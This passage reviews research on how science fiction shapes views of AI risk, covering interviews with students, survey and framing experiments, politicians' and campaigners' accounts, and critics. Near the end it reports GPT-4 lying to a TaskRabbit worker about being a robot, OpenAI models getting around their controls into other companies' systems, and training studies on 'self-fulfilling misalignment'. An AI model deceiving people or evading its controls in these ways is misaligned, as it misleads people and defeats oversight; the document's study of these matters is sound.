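A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so relentlessly negative that they had come to think better of it.

Fifty out of 60 is a far higher proportion than the 14 out of 622 in the British survey, but the difference is weak evidence about Hungary. The British respondents typed a short description into a box, while the Hungarian students talked for up to an hour with interviewers who asked them to imagine a terrible future with robots in it, a request likely to make people think of films. Neither figure measures how often films come to mind when people hear about AI in ordinary life.

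The students' own views of how films had influenced them are also uncertain evidence. Only eight said that science fiction had not affected them, and seven of those eight had brought up science fiction themselves. They may still have been right, since William Gamson's work suggests that people can use a film to illustrate an opinion they got elsewhere. The 52 who reported some influence could be mistaken too. Their interviewer was plainly interested in science fiction, and they may have agreed out of politeness.

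### Before and after ChatGPT

In the first set of interviews, some students said that their only experience of AI was with assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI. Films were often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second set, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied on films less. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. In 2021 one student doubted that a robot could match human creativity in the foreseeable future. By 2024 this confidence in human creativity had largely gone, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

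The theory of availability predicts this, but experience didn't affect everyone the same way. Some thought that using a chatbot showed how exaggerated the films were, while others reasoned that if a machine could already talk this fluently, the films might not be so far-fetched.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time and don't say how many in each group relied on films. Newspapers were also writing far more about AI by 2024, so the change may not be due to chatbot use.

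More recent American figures give another reason not to generalise from these students. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of those aged 18 to 25, 57% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. In the survey by Nader and colleagues five years earlier, younger people were more optimistic than older people. The questions were different, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but young people may no longer be the more optimistic group. More than half of the adults in the 2025 survey had also seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, so they didn't need a film to imagine that kind of failure.

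### Dangers that sound like films

Vicsek and Pinter warn that the public may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, which is almost the reverse of the usual complaint that films frighten people.

Their reasoning starts from the students' habit of connecting the loss of human control with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. The students had sensibly learned to discount those films as exaggerated, and they expected anything like them to be a century or two away. Psychologists have found that people are less inclined to act on a threat that feels distant. So when an engineer warns that an AI system might resist shutdown, listeners may treat the warning as they treat the films, as exaggerated or distant, and do nothing.

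Psychological closeness, or how near a risk feels to one's own life, seems low for AI. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it was that risky for themselves. A participant in a British health study, *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and thought it was "a fantasy world".

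This is an inference, because Vicsek and Pinter didn't test whether the students would dismiss a real warning. Some students also said that recent progress had made the films more believable, so a resemblance to fiction could make a warning more convincing. Jenny Kitzinger had described officials who dismiss the public's concerns as science fiction. If Vicsek and Pinter are right, the public may dismiss experts' warnings in the same way.

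They also worry that vivid stories about machine uprisings draw attention away from biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation, which have no equally memorable plots. The two worries are compatible, since someone can think about *The Terminator* often without believing it could happen. But the second is based on the view that loss of control is a remote problem, which is harder to defend now that the founders of leading AI companies are warning about it. A student who thinks loss of control is 200 years away may be making a worse mistake than one who worries about it too much.

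## Experiments on what stories do to opinions

Researchers could test directly whether films make people afraid of AI by showing some people a film about dangerous AI, showing others something else, and then asking everyone about AI. Hardly anyone seems to have done this. Researchers have instead tested the effects of related material, including a frightening name for a weapon, a film about a friendly robot, stories about cruel governments, and factual warnings about AI.

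### The "killer robots" label

Campaigners who want a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Their critics accuse them of borrowing fear from films. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans. Half answered questions about autonomous or robotic weapons, and the other half answered the same questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". She reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, that the wording made almost no difference. Fifty-five percent of respondents opposed the weapons, most of them strongly.

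Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in 2018, which they summarise in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. It again covers 1,000 Americans, possibly the same ones, so it may not be a second test of the label. It also tests whether reminding people of films changes their opinion of the weapons. Respondents said which films and series they had seen from a list of hits that included several about killer robots. Half did this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. The theory of availability predicts that films sway people's judgement by coming easily to mind, so those who saw the list first should have been more hostile to the weapons. Young and Carpenter found no significant difference in the sample as a whole.

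They did find an effect among heavy viewers of science fiction, who were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and even more opposed if they had just gone through the list. The first result is a correlation that self-selection could explain. The second is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to see the list first. Perhaps the reminder affects only people who have seen many such films. But heavy viewers were a small part of the sample, and a difference that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke.

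Young and Carpenter didn't show anyone a story. A list of titles is a very weak dose of science fiction, and their survey could also have missed a modest effect. By the usual standard, an experiment can reliably detect a difference if it has an 80% chance of finding it. For two groups of 500, the smallest such difference, in standard deviations (SD), is about

2.8 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.18

where 2.8 combines the usual threshold for statistical significance with the 80% chance. An effect of 0.18 SD could matter in politics. If 55% of people oppose a weapon, a shift of that size in the underlying attitude would raise opposition to about 62%.

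Carpenter concluded in 2013 that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". She was probably right about the label. The result is weaker evidence about films, because most of the respondents had presumably been seeing killer robots on screen for years. If *The Terminator* had already made them uneasy, a reminder would add little, so the two halves would give similar answers. Every experiment on this subject has the same problem, because researchers can't easily find people who are new to such stories, and so they usually test the effect of adding one more.

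*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a reply to Carpenter, reports experiments in which opposition to autonomous weapons varied with how the researcher framed the question, and it calls this opposition "contextual".

A more recent experiment tested the effect of describing AI as if it were a person, another habit that people often blame on films. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 American adults seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory articles about either chatbots' language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions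 about losing control of AI, jobs, safety testing, and who is responsible when AI does harm. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

### A film about a friendly robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films in full. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory gets a household robot and befriends it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists investigate a man who says he is building a time machine. Both are science fiction films of about the same length, and the students found them equally absorbing, so any difference in the students' views of robots probably came from the robot in the first film.

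The students who had watched *Robot and Frank* felt they had a much clearer idea of how a robot could help an elderly person. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale, or roughly 1.2 SD, and the difference was still 0.97 points about two weeks later. This is one of the few lasting effects in this research. The film changed what the students could picture, but not necessarily what they knew, because they rated their own understanding and nobody checked it.

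The film had no clear effect on willingness to use such a robot. Willingness was 0.16 points higher in the robot group, but the margin of error ran from about −0.3 to +0.7. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects above about 0.75 standard deviations, so the film could have raised willingness by a useful amount or lowered it slightly.

Appel and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology. In their study, the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel that robots suited their own values, and those who felt this tended to be more willing to use one. But the study randomized only which film each student saw. A student who already liked robots might report both a clear idea of them and a wish to own one, without either causing the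 other. The researchers also suggest that understanding a technology better may put some people off it, which would help to explain why willingness hardly rose overall.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) measured imagination more directly, by looking at which harms people could name. It sorted their answers into 17 types. In a control group without stories, damage to health, loss of services and loss of privacy made up 79% of the answers. The paper used entropy to measure variety, and by that measure the control group's answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across five types. The equivalent number was between seven and eight for people who had stories, and thirteen for people who also took part in an interactive discussion.

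Discussion seems to have added even more than the stories did, which fits William Gamson's view of media as something people use in conversation. But a talkative group tends to score higher on this measure, because people who list more harms usually cover more types. The measure also doesn't show whether people could tell the likely harms from the far-fetched ones.

### *The Hunger Games* and armed rebellion

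The best-known experiments on fiction and politics are not about AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested stories in which ordinary people rebel against a cruel government. The first experiment used 272 adults recruited online. One group read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and then watched about 18 minutes of scenes from the films, a second did the same with the similar series *Divergent*, and a third read and watched nothing. Everyone then rated how justified various actions were against an unjust government, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average rating for armed rebellion was 13 in the group without a story, 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*.

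Scenes of fighting might have this effect without any political story, so one group in the second experiment, which involved 408 students from 28 colleges, watched crashes and fistfights from the *Fast and Furious* films. Jones and Paris report in Good Authority that these clips had no significant effect, while *The Hunger Games* again raised the rating for armed rebellion, from 22 to 31. The comparison is imperfect because the *Fast and Furious* clips, though they contained about as much violence, lasted less than six minutes, a third as long as the *Hunger Games* scenes.

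The third experiment, with 293 students, compared fiction with news. Students who read and watched real reports of the violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014 rated armed rebellion at 23, compared with 29 for those given *The Hunger Games* and 24 for those given neither. Jones and Paris emphasise that fiction did better than news. But the five-point difference between the *Hunger Games* group and the group given neither could easily be due to chance, even by their lenient test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The result also doesn't show that fiction persuades better because it is fiction, since the news reports had no clear ending and described abuses by both sides, while *The Hunger Games* leaves little doubt about who is in the right.

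Across all three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the rating for armed rebellion from 20 to 27, a difference of very roughly 0.3 SD. This is fairly strong evidence that brief exposure to fiction can change what people say is justified. Only 2 of 973 participants correctly guessed the expected result, so people probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. Most still thought rebellion was rarely justified, and their views of peaceful civil disobedience didn't change. They also trusted politicians about as much as the control group did, although critics often say that dark stories make people cynical.

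As far as one can tell from the numbers, the story had a similar effect on people who already knew it. This suggests that it worked partly as a reminder, so the effect may wear off. Jones and Paris didn't question people again later.

*The Hunger Games* made people more accepting of the kind of action its heroine takes, as Albert Bandura's theory of learning from characters would predict. Films about AI may have a similar effect, but their heroes rarely lobby for safety tests. In *Terminator 2*, for example, they blow up the laboratory of the company developing the AI. If the effect carries over, such films would make sabotage seem a little more acceptable without making anyone better prepared to support a workable law. This is an inference from stories about governments, and a fairly inexpensive experiment could test it.

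### Stories about the reader's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments in which people helped to write the story. Each participant filled in a form about their life. An AI system used the answers to write the start of an event, predict how the event would affect that person, and work out a plot. The participant then continued the story for six or seven minutes, while the system suggested the next few words whenever they paused. Participants wrote most of the text themselves and accepted about one suggestion in six across both experiments.

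The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about science funding. The participants who co-wrote a story imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. A second group read a fixed story about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer. A third group used the same writing system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, was about satellite security and had the same three kinds of group. The co-writers imagined an ordinary day disrupted by an attack on satellites, and the fixed story, from a NATO workshop, also described how an attack would affect daily life.

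Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the risk felt to people's own lives and, separately, their views on policy. They reported the differences between groups in standard deviations (SD). The table gives the effect of co-writing and, in brackets, how often a randomly chosen co-writer would score higher than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group. If co-writing made no difference, this would be 50%. If the scores in both groups follow the usual bell curve, an effect of 0.54 SD raises it to 65%, because 0.54 divided by the square root of 2 is 0.38, and 65% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.38.

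| Measure | Against the fixed story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 SD (60%) | 0.80 SD (71%) |
| Science funding: policy views | 0.16 SD (55%) | 0.10 SD (53%), possibly chance |
| Satellite security: how close the risk felt | 0.38 SD (61%) | 0.90 SD (74%) |
| Satellite security: policy views | 0.54 SD (65%) | 0.67 SD (68%) |

Both risks came to feel closer by similar amounts, but participants' views on policy changed much more for satellites than for science funding. A researcher who measured only closeness would have wrongly concluded that the two stories were equally persuasive.

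Subtracting the table's first column from its second gives a rough estimate of the effect of the fixed stories, which were more like ordinary fiction. Compared with unrelated writing, reading a fixed story seems to have made the risks feel closer by about 0.4 to 0.5 SD. It moved policy views by about −0.06 SD on science funding and 0.13 SD on satellites, though both changes could be due to chance. The stories were two short texts, so they don't show what a novel or a film would do. But the results don't support the idea that making a danger vivid is enough to change what people want done about it.

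Ashkinaze and colleagues think that views on satellites moved more because fewer people had settled opinions about them. Science funding had received about 30 times more news coverage than satellites in the previous two years. In the science experiment, co-writing moved policy views by 0.32 SD relative to the fixed story among people who said they knew little about the subject, and hardly at all among the rest. This explanation seems plausible, although the two experiments also used different questions. One of the two science questions was about how much people had benefited personally from American science over the past decade, and imagining a wait for a doctor would probably not change their answers.

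If this explanation is right, a story should be less likely to change people's general opinion of AI now than a few years ago, because the news is full of AI and most people have formed a view. A story might have more influence on a narrower question that few people have considered, such as whether users should be able to see the instructions a company gives its AI.

Some of the participants' comments concern public readiness more directly. Of those who explained what had worked in the satellite experiment, 23% described rehearsing what they would do in an attack, and 35% said they had not realised how much they depended on satellites, for card payments among other things. Clarke warned about the same kind of hidden dependence in his telephone story, "Dial F for Frankenstein". Other participants complained that they had become too caught up in their own troubles to keep thinking about policy,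 or that the scenario was "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

These results all come from questions that people answered immediately after writing, so nobody knows how long the effects last. The method depends on how close a risk feels, not on whether it is real, so a government or company could presumably also use it to make people fear a false danger.

### Warnings about AI itself

A few recent experiments have tested warnings about AI, but they used factual writing or forecasts. In one, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI, some of which presented it as a threat to human existence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that such warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This counts against Vicsek and Pinter's worry that talk of machine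 uprisings draws attention away from biased decisions and lost jobs. But, as the review says, warnings could still affect which problems governments and funders choose to work on.

Hou and colleagues also gave a separate group of 97 people excerpts from three alarming articles, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". After reading them, people took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. For views of AI's effect on society, the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change, though this figure measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The evidence on safety testing is weaker because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, and the second set may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the articles.

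The result was inconclusive for losing control of AI, the fear closest to a film plot. People's expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed. The articles made people think worse of AI overall but did not clearly make them expect the disaster familiar from films.

The analysis compares these 97 people's answers only with their own earlier ones. Someone who is asked the same question before and after reading a frightening article can easily guess what the researchers want to know. Hou and colleagues assigned people to the articles at random, so they could have run a stronger test by comparing this group's changes with those of the 718 people who read neutral articles.

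*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a similar experiment on AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, and randomly gave each one of four texts. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes in vivid detail how AI might develop over the next few years. The others were a sober explanation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe at all. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

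The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the increase could have been due to chance, and no text clearly moved them more than another. They found Russell's explanation the most convincing. One expert, asked what was wrong with the text they had read, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field's survey was too small to confirm his suggestion that experts have firm views of the world that a short text can't shift, though he may be right. Only 87 experts got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so a comparison between two texts could reliably detect only effects above about 0.85 SD. Even the As-If Machine, which was designed to make risks feel real to people, never moved policy views by more than 0.67 SD. The experts' opinions also had limited room to change, because 77% already agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic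 risks.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments showed people a story in which AI is dangerous and then measured what they thought of AI. Researchers have come close. For example, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested how written frames and pictures affect support for developing, funding or banning AI. But a picture of a menacing robot has no plot, and many theories of how fiction persuades depend on plot. In July 2026, Vicsek and Pinter still described the effects of dark AI stories on the public's view of the future as "under-researched".

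Nobody seems to have tested the effect of explaining HAL's behavior either. Researchers could show *2001* to two groups and an unrelated film to a third, then give one of the *2001* groups Clarke's account of HAL's conflicting orders. They could ask separately what people can imagine going wrong with AI, how likely they think it is, and which of several policies would reduce the danger. If the explanation matters, the group that read it should do better on the last question, even if both *2001* groups are equally worried.

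Such a trial would need about 610 people in each group, or more than 1,800 altogether, to detect an effect of 0.16 SD reliably, and most of them would have to sit through a film that lasts well over two hours. The researchers should also question everyone again some months later. Appel and colleagues did a follow-up after two weeks, with 56 students. Using short clips, as Jones and Paris did, would be cheaper, but a clip of HAL refusing to open the doors leaves out most of what a viewer might learn from the film.

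Even a large trial couldn't settle the popular claim about decades of films, because seeing a first film about a rogue machine, perhaps at the age of ten, might have quite a different effect from seeing another one later. Researchers could try to find children who haven't yet seen such films and follow them for years, but they could hardly control what the children watched.

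## Accounts from politicians, campaigners and AI researchers

Some people who work on AI or make decisions about it have said which stories influenced them, and a few have written stories to influence others. People can look back over decades of films, which no experiment can follow them through. But memory is unreliable, and many of these people have something to gain, so it helps to ask whether they would have said the same if the story had made no difference.

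### Campaigners against autonomous weapons

Scholars of international relations often said that popular culture affects policy, but they rarely checked whether it does. Charli Carpenter, who tested the "killer robots" label in a poll, also studied the people who use it. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) drew on long interviews with leading campaigners and her observation of their main events.

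The campaign grew out of earlier disarmament work, not films. Several of the organisations behind it had already won treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, and autonomous weapons were a natural next step. Films became useful later, because they gave people on opposite sides something to talk about. For example, a disarmament campaigner and an army lawyer have probably both seen *The Terminator*, though they may have little else in common. William Gamson's account of media as a resource for conversation would predict this.

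The same films also made it harder for campaigners to be taken seriously, because critics could say they had seen too many movies. Campaigners still brought up science fiction. In 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published articles called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

Campaigners might have denied that *The Terminator* inspired them even if it had, because their opponents accused them of scaremongering. Their denial is more credible because they had previously worked on landmines, and because Carpenter watched them at work as well as asking them questions. But organisers can't say whether the films made the public more willing to listen.

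### Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order*, that he had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

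Two days later, Fortune (2023) strengthened the claim by writing that the Entity "helped inspire" the order, although it also printed Reed's remark, including the word "if". The A.V. Club went further with its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, and its article wrongly called Reed the chief of staff.

Boak and O'Brien's own report contradicts the stronger versions. It describes months of meetings, including two cabinet meetings and two meetings of the president's science advisers. In June, the month before the film opened, Biden told a group of civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. These fakes led him to make labelling AI-generated material a priority.

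The order does resemble the film in one way, because its definition of the most powerful models includes those that could escape human control through deception. But AI researchers had been warning about this for years, and many had repeated the warning in public that spring.

Reed was there, so his account is more reliable than most stories of this kind. But he was describing someone else's thoughts, and he may have made the remark mainly to give reporters something to quote. His account shows, at most, that the film added to a worry Biden already had. Reed did not describe Biden asking an expert whether the plot was realistic, as Reagan did after *WarGames*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so anything the film contributed to it was in force for less than fifteen months.

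### Readers who came to AI safety through novels

Max Harms writes novels about AI and works as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a November 2025 essay, he argued that fiction changes the world more than people admit. He repeated several familiar examples, including *WarGames* and a version of the Biden story in which the president "grew concerned" after watching a film, and gave less familiar evidence about AI researchers.

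Harms reports that several people in AI safety credit his novel *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the danger. One reader replied that Harms's trilogy was a major reason for their concern. It had helped them grasp the difference between a mind with more of the same intelligence and one with a different kind, and this led them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work. The reader went from fiction to nonfiction to learn more, much as Wei Dai recommends.

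A much better-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. Yudkowsky wrote it even though he had complained a few years earlier about people who reason from fictional evidence. Harms names three researchers, Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász, who have called it central to their involvement in reducing existential risk. At a 2014 reunion of people connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, a group looked for questions that would split them in half. The first question that did so was whether they were there because of this novel.

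That is a remarkable result for any book, but the people at the reunion had all stayed involved. Most readers presumably enjoyed the novel and carried on as before. To measure its influence, researchers would have to compare all its readers with similar people who never came across it, and nobody seems to have done so.

The novel is also mostly about reasoning, so it is an odd example of a story that taught people to fear AI. It probably had this effect by making a way of thinking attractive and introducing readers to a community that already worried about AI. The astronomers who told Clarke that his books had led them to their careers may have had a similar experience. Surveys about robots would not measure this kind of influence.

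Harms says he came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical writing, and he doubts that the novel mattered more than the nonfiction. He also admits that he once confidently told someone at a party that the Disney company didn't own Disney World, which he had picked up from a science fiction novel.

One reader thought that people hide the influence of fiction because they want to appear to base their decisions on serious papers. This is plausible for a minister or a professor. But Yudkowsky's readers may mention his novel to show that they belong to the group, so they could be overstating its influence.

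### *AI 2027*

Some people, finding no suitable story about AI risk, have written their own. The most successful is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research while a Chinese rival catches up. In one ending the company races on and its AI kills nearly everyone, but in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

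When the technology writer Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo how this differed from speculative fiction, he said that people write most fiction to entertain or to prove a point, but that he had been trying to guess what would actually happen.

The AI 2027 scenario reached people whom few novelists reach. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, complains that Vice President Vance had mentioned it and The New York Times had praised it. Its effect on policy is much less clear. In a May 2025 interview, Vance said he had read it, but he also worried that China might not pause if the United States did. In the scenario, that worry leads to the ending in which everyone dies. Vance may have taken the idea of a race from the scenario without accepting its warning, or he may already have thought this way.

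Critics object to the scenario's fictional form as much as to its forecast. Marcus calls it "a work of fiction" that people should not have taken so seriously, and reports that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was annoyed when Kokotajlo moved his predicted dates later. A Gizmodo writer who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios argues that such writing starts with an apocalyptic ending and works backwards, and that readers are taken in even when the author is open about the method. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, calls the scenario "disguised fan fiction" presented as policy advice.

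Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they wrote the scenario forwards, one period at a time, with no particular ending in mind, and added the hopeful branch afterwards. The delay that Marcus celebrated partly reversed in November 2026, when they sharply shortened their forecasts. Todd's scoring put the scenario among the more accurate forecasts, so those who dismissed it as fantasy were wrong about the part that can be checked so far.

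That doesn't make either ending likely, because a story with many steps can get the early ones right and still go wrong later. Kokotajlo's team can publish its uncertainty alongside the story, but a busy politician will probably remember the story. Putting a year in the title made this worse. Moving a date by a couple of years is an ordinary correction for a forecaster, but someone who had planned around 2027 may feel cheated, as Krishnan apparently did.

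### A spy in the bookshop and a murder in utopia

Harms published his essay on the same day as his novel *Red Heart*, which is about China and advanced AI. He thinks hardly any fiction reflects how present AI systems work, and he wanted to write an entertaining story that would teach readers about them. He wrote that *Red Heart* was "probably not" that story, but that he was trying.

He had trouble getting *Red Heart* to readers. Few literary agents were interested, and one thought that even with luck it wouldn't be in shops until 2027, so he published it himself and now depends on word of mouth. Clarke had similar trouble with *Prelude to Space*. People who hear about *Red Heart* from friends in AI safety are unlikely to need persuading, as was true of Clarke's first readers. There is no evidence yet that the book has changed anyone's mind.

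The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, has tried hopeful stories instead. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She argues that people can't steer towards a good future they have never imagined. The students in Budapest also had difficulty imagining one.

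The institute's Worldbuilding Competition asks teams to imagine futures with friendly AI. Entries have included a central AI that shares out goods fairly and digital nations with no territory. The institute also started the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, with Hollywood, Health & Society and others, for television scripts in which people use AI fairly. The first contest opened in 2022. In the winning script, the first murder in a generation unsettles the residents of a town where AI serves everyone equally.

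So even the winning script in a contest for positive futures relied on a murder, which supports the Budapest student's point about drama. The script could still serve the contest's purpose if viewers followed the murder and came away with a picture of a town worth living in. But even a prize-winning script reaches few people until someone films it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the contests changed even the entrants' views, although that would be fairly easy. *Robot and Frank* gave students a clearer picture of a helpful robot, but it is unclear whether it made them want one, so a filmed script might do no more.

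### Do the stories mislead, and whom do they serve?

Several critics argued in 2026 that the frightening stories people tell about AI are themselves a problem. Some of these stories are presented as true. Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) starts with one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on two television programmes and in The New York Times. In Harari's account, OpenAI's model GPT-4 couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people, to solve it. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker believed it.

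Gefter calls this "wildly misleading". Researchers had told the model to use TaskRabbit and given it a false identity and a credit card. The plan to hire a human, which makes the story sound like the opening of a film, was largely the researchers' own. Gefter concludes that stories about machines that want to survive or manipulate people reveal more about people than about language models.

She is right about Harari's version, which changed in the retelling much as the Biden story did. But the lie came from the model, not the researchers. When asked to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. A fair version would be less frightening but still worth telling. The case for concern also no longer depends on this story, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around their controls and into other companies' systems without anyone telling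 them to.

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, Philip Ball accuses the AI industry of using a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and the public's awe of technical genius, to set the terms of the debate. If only a few brilliant men can build something so dangerous, he argues, only they seem qualified to talk about it. Ball was writing after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from, and he thinks that even arguing over whether the figure should be 10% or 1% concedes too much.

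Ball's complaint about journalism is fair, since Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check like a measurement. His claim that the industry imposed the idea is harder to accept. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good described the problem of control in the 1960s, before the industry existed, and Ball mentions Bostrom's 2014 book. Coxon gave up his job to criticise his employers. Ball could answer that people like Coxon sincerely believe the myth, and he says the technology companies now seem to believe it too. But then both sincerity and cynicism would count as evidence for his theory, and it is difficult to say what would count against it. The warnings could also be true even if companies profit from them.

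The historian Jill Lepore is more interested in power than in extinction. In Kane's *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, an interview about her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, she describes a future in which machines owned by companies govern people without their consent. She wants to know how the robots got their power and who gave it to them, which films about robot overlords usually skip. She admires E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in separate cells and a machine provides everything until it breaks down. She thinks the technology leaders who are building such a world read a lot of science fiction but read it badly. She cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argued in 2017 that when Silicon Valley imagines an AI that pursues one goal and harms everything else in the process, it is describing its own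 companies.

The charge has some support. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) discusses why Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman all say they like the novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist. Banks's Culture is a society without money or poverty, so billionaires would seem to have no role in it.

However, unelected superintelligent machines also run the Culture, and the humans are mostly delighted. This resembles Lepore's Artificial State, but presented as a paradise. Altman and the others may have understood that part of the books and liked it. If so, any mistake they made is more about politics than reading, and better literary criticism wouldn't correct it. Lepore's question about who hands over the power is still a good one, and *2001* prompts it too, since officials put HAL in charge of the ship's doors and air.

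In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, agrees with Lepore about bad readers. He wonders why Altman referred to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, when introducing a new version of ChatGPT, and why AI researchers keep joking about building Skynet. He also sees a contradiction in companies that call AI terribly dangerous yet insist on building it as fast as possible. He thinks AI seems inevitable because of human choices and imagination, and that people could choose differently.

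David Kirby's work offers a simpler explanation for *Her*. The film shows a pleasant voice that works well, and an engineer can want the voice without wanting the heartbreak. The jokes about Skynet may just be nervous ones. The employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently agree with Finn that the pace is a choice, not inevitable. But one company can't easily make that choice alone, and imagining AI differently wouldn't remove its competitors.

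### Stories in the training data

Finn also claims that stories about what AI might be "shape what AI *actually becomes*", and he means this literally. Companies train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text is about machines that turn on their makers. A model that has learned how an AI in a story behaves might behave the same way when someone tells it that it is an AI. Alex Turner, one of the researchers whom Harms lists as readers of the Harry Potter novel, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

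If the objection is correct, a story could do harm without changing any human reader's mind. Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One version learned from ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a list of blocked terms that included fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in difficult situations for one version and well for the other.

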